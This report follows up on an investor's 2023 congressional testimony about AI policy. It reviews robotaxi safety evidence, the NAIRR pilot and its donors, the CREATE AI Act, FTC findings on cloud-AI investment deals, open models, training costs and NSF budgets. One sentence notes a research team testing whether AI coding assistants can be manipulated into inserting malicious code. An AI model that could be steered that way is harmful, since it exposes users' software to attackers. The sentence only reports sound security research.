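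Deaths are far rarer, so measuring them takes much longer. When Kalra and Paddock of RAND published *Driving to Safety* (2016), there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. If the developer rewrote the software during that time, it would be unclear how many of the earlier miles still counted. Simulation can help by putting a car through dangerous situations that it might meet only once in millions of miles, but the reliability of the results depends on how closely the simulator imitates real roads.

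### Robotaxis after the hearing

Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had told the committee that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had to succeed, and complained that federal rules limited it to 2,500 cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The accident bore out Farshchi's warning that nobody yet knew all the ways these cars could fail. Counting accident-free miles probably would not have revealed this failure in advance.

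Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has produced the best evidence that such cars can meet his standard. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries for the driverless cars. This is the company's own analysis, and it covers only the places where Waymo chose to operate. The cars had driven only about a fifth of the distance RAND calculated was needed to assess deaths, but that was enough to show a large difference in injuries, which are much more common.

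Waymo fits its equipment to existing cars, but Zoox built a vehicle from scratch, with two facing benches and no steering wheel. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told Masters of Scale why. In an ordinary car the front seat is the safest place to sit, she said, whereas Zoox could design its vehicle around passengers and give it backup systems and better-placed sensors. Federal standards assume that a car has a driver's controls, so Zoox needed an exemption, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted for demonstration purposes in August 2025. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas the following month and began taking people from a waiting list in San Francisco in November.

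NHTSA came closest to Farshchi's audit in January 2025, when it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case, the reasoned argument that its vehicles are safe enough. In April, under the new administration, the agency eased its crash-reporting rules and made more vehicles eligible for exemptions. In September, it announced plans to rewrite the standards that assume a human driver. None of these measures required a self-driving car to match a human driver's accident record before carrying passengers.

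## How his claims and proposals fared, June 2023 to December 2026

### NAIRR and its donors

Farshchi had asked Congress to authorise NAIRR and pay for it. The NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024, before Congress had done either, with help from other federal agencies and donations from companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose hold on computing power had worried him, were all on the NSF's early list of partners. The pledges the NSF described, including theirs, varied widely.

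| Donor | Pledge to the pilot |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and access to AI models |
| Amazon | Cloud credits and AI services for at least 20 research projects |
| Google | Mainly licences for its online programming notebooks, plus datasets and competitions |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud service |
| Voltage Park | One million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips |
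| Cerebras | Time on computers built around its own AI chips |
| Department of Energy | Time on the Summit supercomputer and access to AI test equipment |

Microsoft's credits and Nvidia's cloud computing were worth $44 million together, less than half of what Farshchi said it cost to train one large model. Voltage Park's million hours of chip time would run a thousand chips for about six weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using nearly three times as many hours, on a similar chip, to train its V3 model in 2024.

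The donations were unlikely to weaken the three companies' hold on the market. Researchers can spend Azure credits only on Azure, and those who have set up their software and data there have a reason to stay when the credits run out. Voltage Park and Cerebras gained a way to reach researchers who might otherwise have used a bigger company's machines, but the amounts were too small to change the market in either direction.

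The pilot had reached over 800 research projects and thousands of students and other users by September 2026, according to NSF. Some awards were very small. Yun Huang, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, received computing resources worth $15,000, according to the university's School of Information Sciences (2025). Farshchi's $100 million would have paid for more than 6,600 awards of that size.

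NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gave five examples of what users did with the resource. One team trained a model to recognise agricultural pests from a collection of 134 million captioned images. Another worked on planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a group in Louisiana tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding malicious code to otherwise normal programs. None of this required a model on the scale of OpenAI's. NSF also described startups and small businesses as intended users, but all five examples were academic.

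The Trump administration kept the programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean, lasting organisation to run NAIRR and for more partnerships with companies. The plan also addressed Farshchi's complaint about access to compute, but with a different remedy. Startups and universities often could not afford the long contracts that large cloud providers wanted, so the administration proposed developing financial markets for compute, like those for commodities. In such a market, a startup could buy a month of chip time from any company with some to spare, without a public subsidy.

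The NSF invited bids in September 2025 to run a permanent operations centre, and a year later chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) put the award at $35 million over five years. It pays for management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

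That is $7 million a year, compared with about $58 million a year in the task force's plan, which left about $350 million over six years for everything other than computers, data and similar resources. The gap is larger for the resources themselves. The task force wanted $2.25 billion for them, but NAIRR still depends on what agencies and companies agree to contribute. The NSF has separate money for some public machines, and its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) included $81.45 million to continue building a large computing facility for researchers.

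### Two attempts at a NAIRR law

In July 2023, a month after the hearing, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. The House science committee approved it on 11 September 2024 along with eight other AI bills, as Axios (2024) reported, but that Congress ended without passing it.

Jay Obernolte, who had questioned witnesses at the 2023 hearing, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, including Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, who had also taken part in the hearing. The committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. LegiScan had recorded no vote in the full House by early September.

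Opposition on the committee therefore cannot explain why the bill has moved so slowly. The technology industry doesn't seem to see it as a threat either. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) listed as a supporter the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A resource that buys time on their clouds, or gets researchers started on them, is good for their business.

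NAIRR has no law of its own, which makes it easier to shrink or close. The NSF can move it "beyond the pilot stage", as it promised in its 2027 budget request, but a later director could reverse that. Even with a law, Congress would still have to approve its funding each year.

### Investors' money and investors' clouds

Farshchi showed the committee no contracts to support his claim that Google and Microsoft tied their investments in AI startups to their own clouds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, could demand them. In January 2024 it ordered the companies involved to provide information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

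*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025, found that the AI developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. That supports the core of Farshchi's claim, although a large portion is less than all of it. Amazon, which he had not accused, also became an investor of this kind when it announced its first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion, three months after the hearing.

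The staff also described rights that a cloud provider would not ordinarily get from a customer, such as a share of the developer's revenue or a say in some of its decisions. They warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers, leave rivals short of compute and skilled engineers, and give the cloud provider sensitive information about a company it competes with. But they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the discussion of possible harms. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

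Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that large technology companies help fund, testified to a House subcommittee in April 2025 that such deals help competition. There is a good argument for that view. Training a large model takes more money than most venture capital firms can provide, and a cloud provider can supply the cash and the chips. If Microsoft had been unable to recover some of its investment as cloud revenue, it might have offered OpenAI less or built everything itself. Google would then have faced one fewer serious competitor.

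Later contracts show that OpenAI and Anthropic could at least add suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing in January 2025, and its right to match rival offers that October. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the following month. It had already ordered large amounts of computing from Oracle and from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Anthropic already used Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

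This is less lock-in than Farshchi described, but the three companies still benefited greatly. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services in the same agreement that let it buy cloud services from other companies. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside the $30 billion that Anthropic committed to spend on Microsoft's cloud. A startup without Anthropic's revenue or reputation could hardly get three such large companies to bid for its business.

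Oracle and CoreWeave became serious competitors in AI computing without the federal incentives that Farshchi had wanted for companies in their position. Private demand was enough, although CoreWeave also had Nvidia as a shareholder and chip supplier.

### MosaicML and the open models

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, announced on 26 June 2023 that it was buying MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, including payments to retain staff. Farshchi had praised MosaicML to Congress four days earlier. Talks over a sale of that size usually take weeks, so they had probably begun before he testified, though confidentiality normally prevents an investor from mentioning them. The sale was Lux's second success with Naveen Rao, MosaicML's chief executive, after Nervana.

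MosaicML was two years old and had about 60 employees when Databricks bought it. The price is good evidence that a small team could build something valuable in AI without belonging to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It is weaker evidence that such a team could challenge those companies, because MosaicML lost its independence before it had tried for long. Databricks was not one of the three cloud providers, but its products ran on their clouds before and after the purchase.

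MosaicML's technical lead did not last either. Farshchi had written that its model could handle long texts in a way that even OpenAI's latest models could not. In November 2023, OpenAI announced a model that could handle longer texts than MosaicML's. In March 2024, Databricks released DBRX, an open model that cost around $10 million to build and was largely the work of the former MosaicML team. Within weeks Meta, which had vastly more compute, overtook it with Llama 3, another open model.

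Open models have since come much closer to the best private ones, mainly because of Chinese developers. Farshchi was right to take them seriously when many people considered them poor substitutes. A hospital that wants to keep its records in-house now gives up far less capability by using one. But he had hoped that American startups would lead the way, and prominent American open models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come from large companies. Moonshot, which makes the open model Kimi, is a startup founded in 2023, but it is Chinese, and Alibaba, a large Chinese cloud provider, is a major investor.

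The Chinese models are also stronger evidence for his warning about China than the counts of papers and patents he used in 2023, but they do not show that his remedy would have worked. NAIRR's budget would not have funded many models able to compete with Kimi, and an open American model helps Chinese developers as well as American ones.

### What a leading model costs

Farshchi put the cost of training the largest language models at over $100 million, and Sam Altman had said the same of GPT-4 that spring. The figure is now badly out of date. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027.

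Leading developers do not usually publish what they spend on a model, so a comparison with December 2026 is rough. If Farshchi's figure of $100 million for a training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since the hearing, it would have reached about $2 billion. The $2.25 billion that the task force wanted for NAIRR's resources would then pay for one training run instead of 22.

DeepSeek, which followed close behind the leaders, put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming chips rented for $2 an hour each. That leaves out salaries and all earlier experiments, so it is not the cost of starting such a company. It does suggest that a public programme could support useful open models long after it had lost any chance of matching the leaders. Farshchi's case for subsidised compute is stronger as a way to support such models than as a way to put startups level with OpenAI.

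### Larger grants, smaller budgets

Farshchi had also wanted the NSF to concentrate more money on top researchers. The clearest step in that direction was a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for scientific research. The NSF said it put in $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project gave one team enough money for ambitious work and would let anyone use the results, two aims that Farshchi had admitted were in tension.

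The NSF has also planned "Tech Labs", full-time teams that would receive money as they reached agreed milestones and have more freedom than a typical university project. That resembles the concentrated funding he had in mind. In its 2027 budget request, the NSF also says it wants to try "Golden Tickets", which typically let one reviewer back an unusual proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. This runs counter to his approach, because the tickets are meant for ideas that established opinion might miss, and known leaders in a field seldom need them.

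These programmes have not replaced ordinary grants. In the 2025 fiscal year, universities and colleges submitted 38,047 proposals across all fields of science, and the NSF funded 7,506 of them. This is far from backing only a few stars, though the totals do not show how the NSF divided its AI money.

The size of the budget has become a more pressing question than how to share it. The NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025 and requested $655 million for 2027, about a third less. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reported that in April 2025 the agency began cancelling grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes and other AI topics. Farshchi had argued for choosing the strongest investigators, which is different from cancelling projects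 because of their subject.

Congress has resisted the deepest cuts, providing $8.75 billion for the whole NSF in 2026 after the administration asked for $3.9 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The request for 2027 was again about $4 billion. If Congress agreed to it, larger grants for a few AI teams would leave much less for everyone else than they would have when Farshchi proposed them.

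Funding for defence research fared better. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* put the Defense Department's increase for 2026 at $4.9 billion, or 3%. But most of the department's R&D budget pays for developing and testing military equipment, so the increase does not show whether the department gave larger grants to fewer AI researchers.

### Later interviews

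Farshchi has continued to give interviews, appearing on the podcast of the space-industry publication Payload, on "Tech. Cars. Machines." in March 2025, and on "We The Builders" in 2025 and April 2026. It is unclear from the record whether his views on AI, competition or regulation have changed since the hearing.
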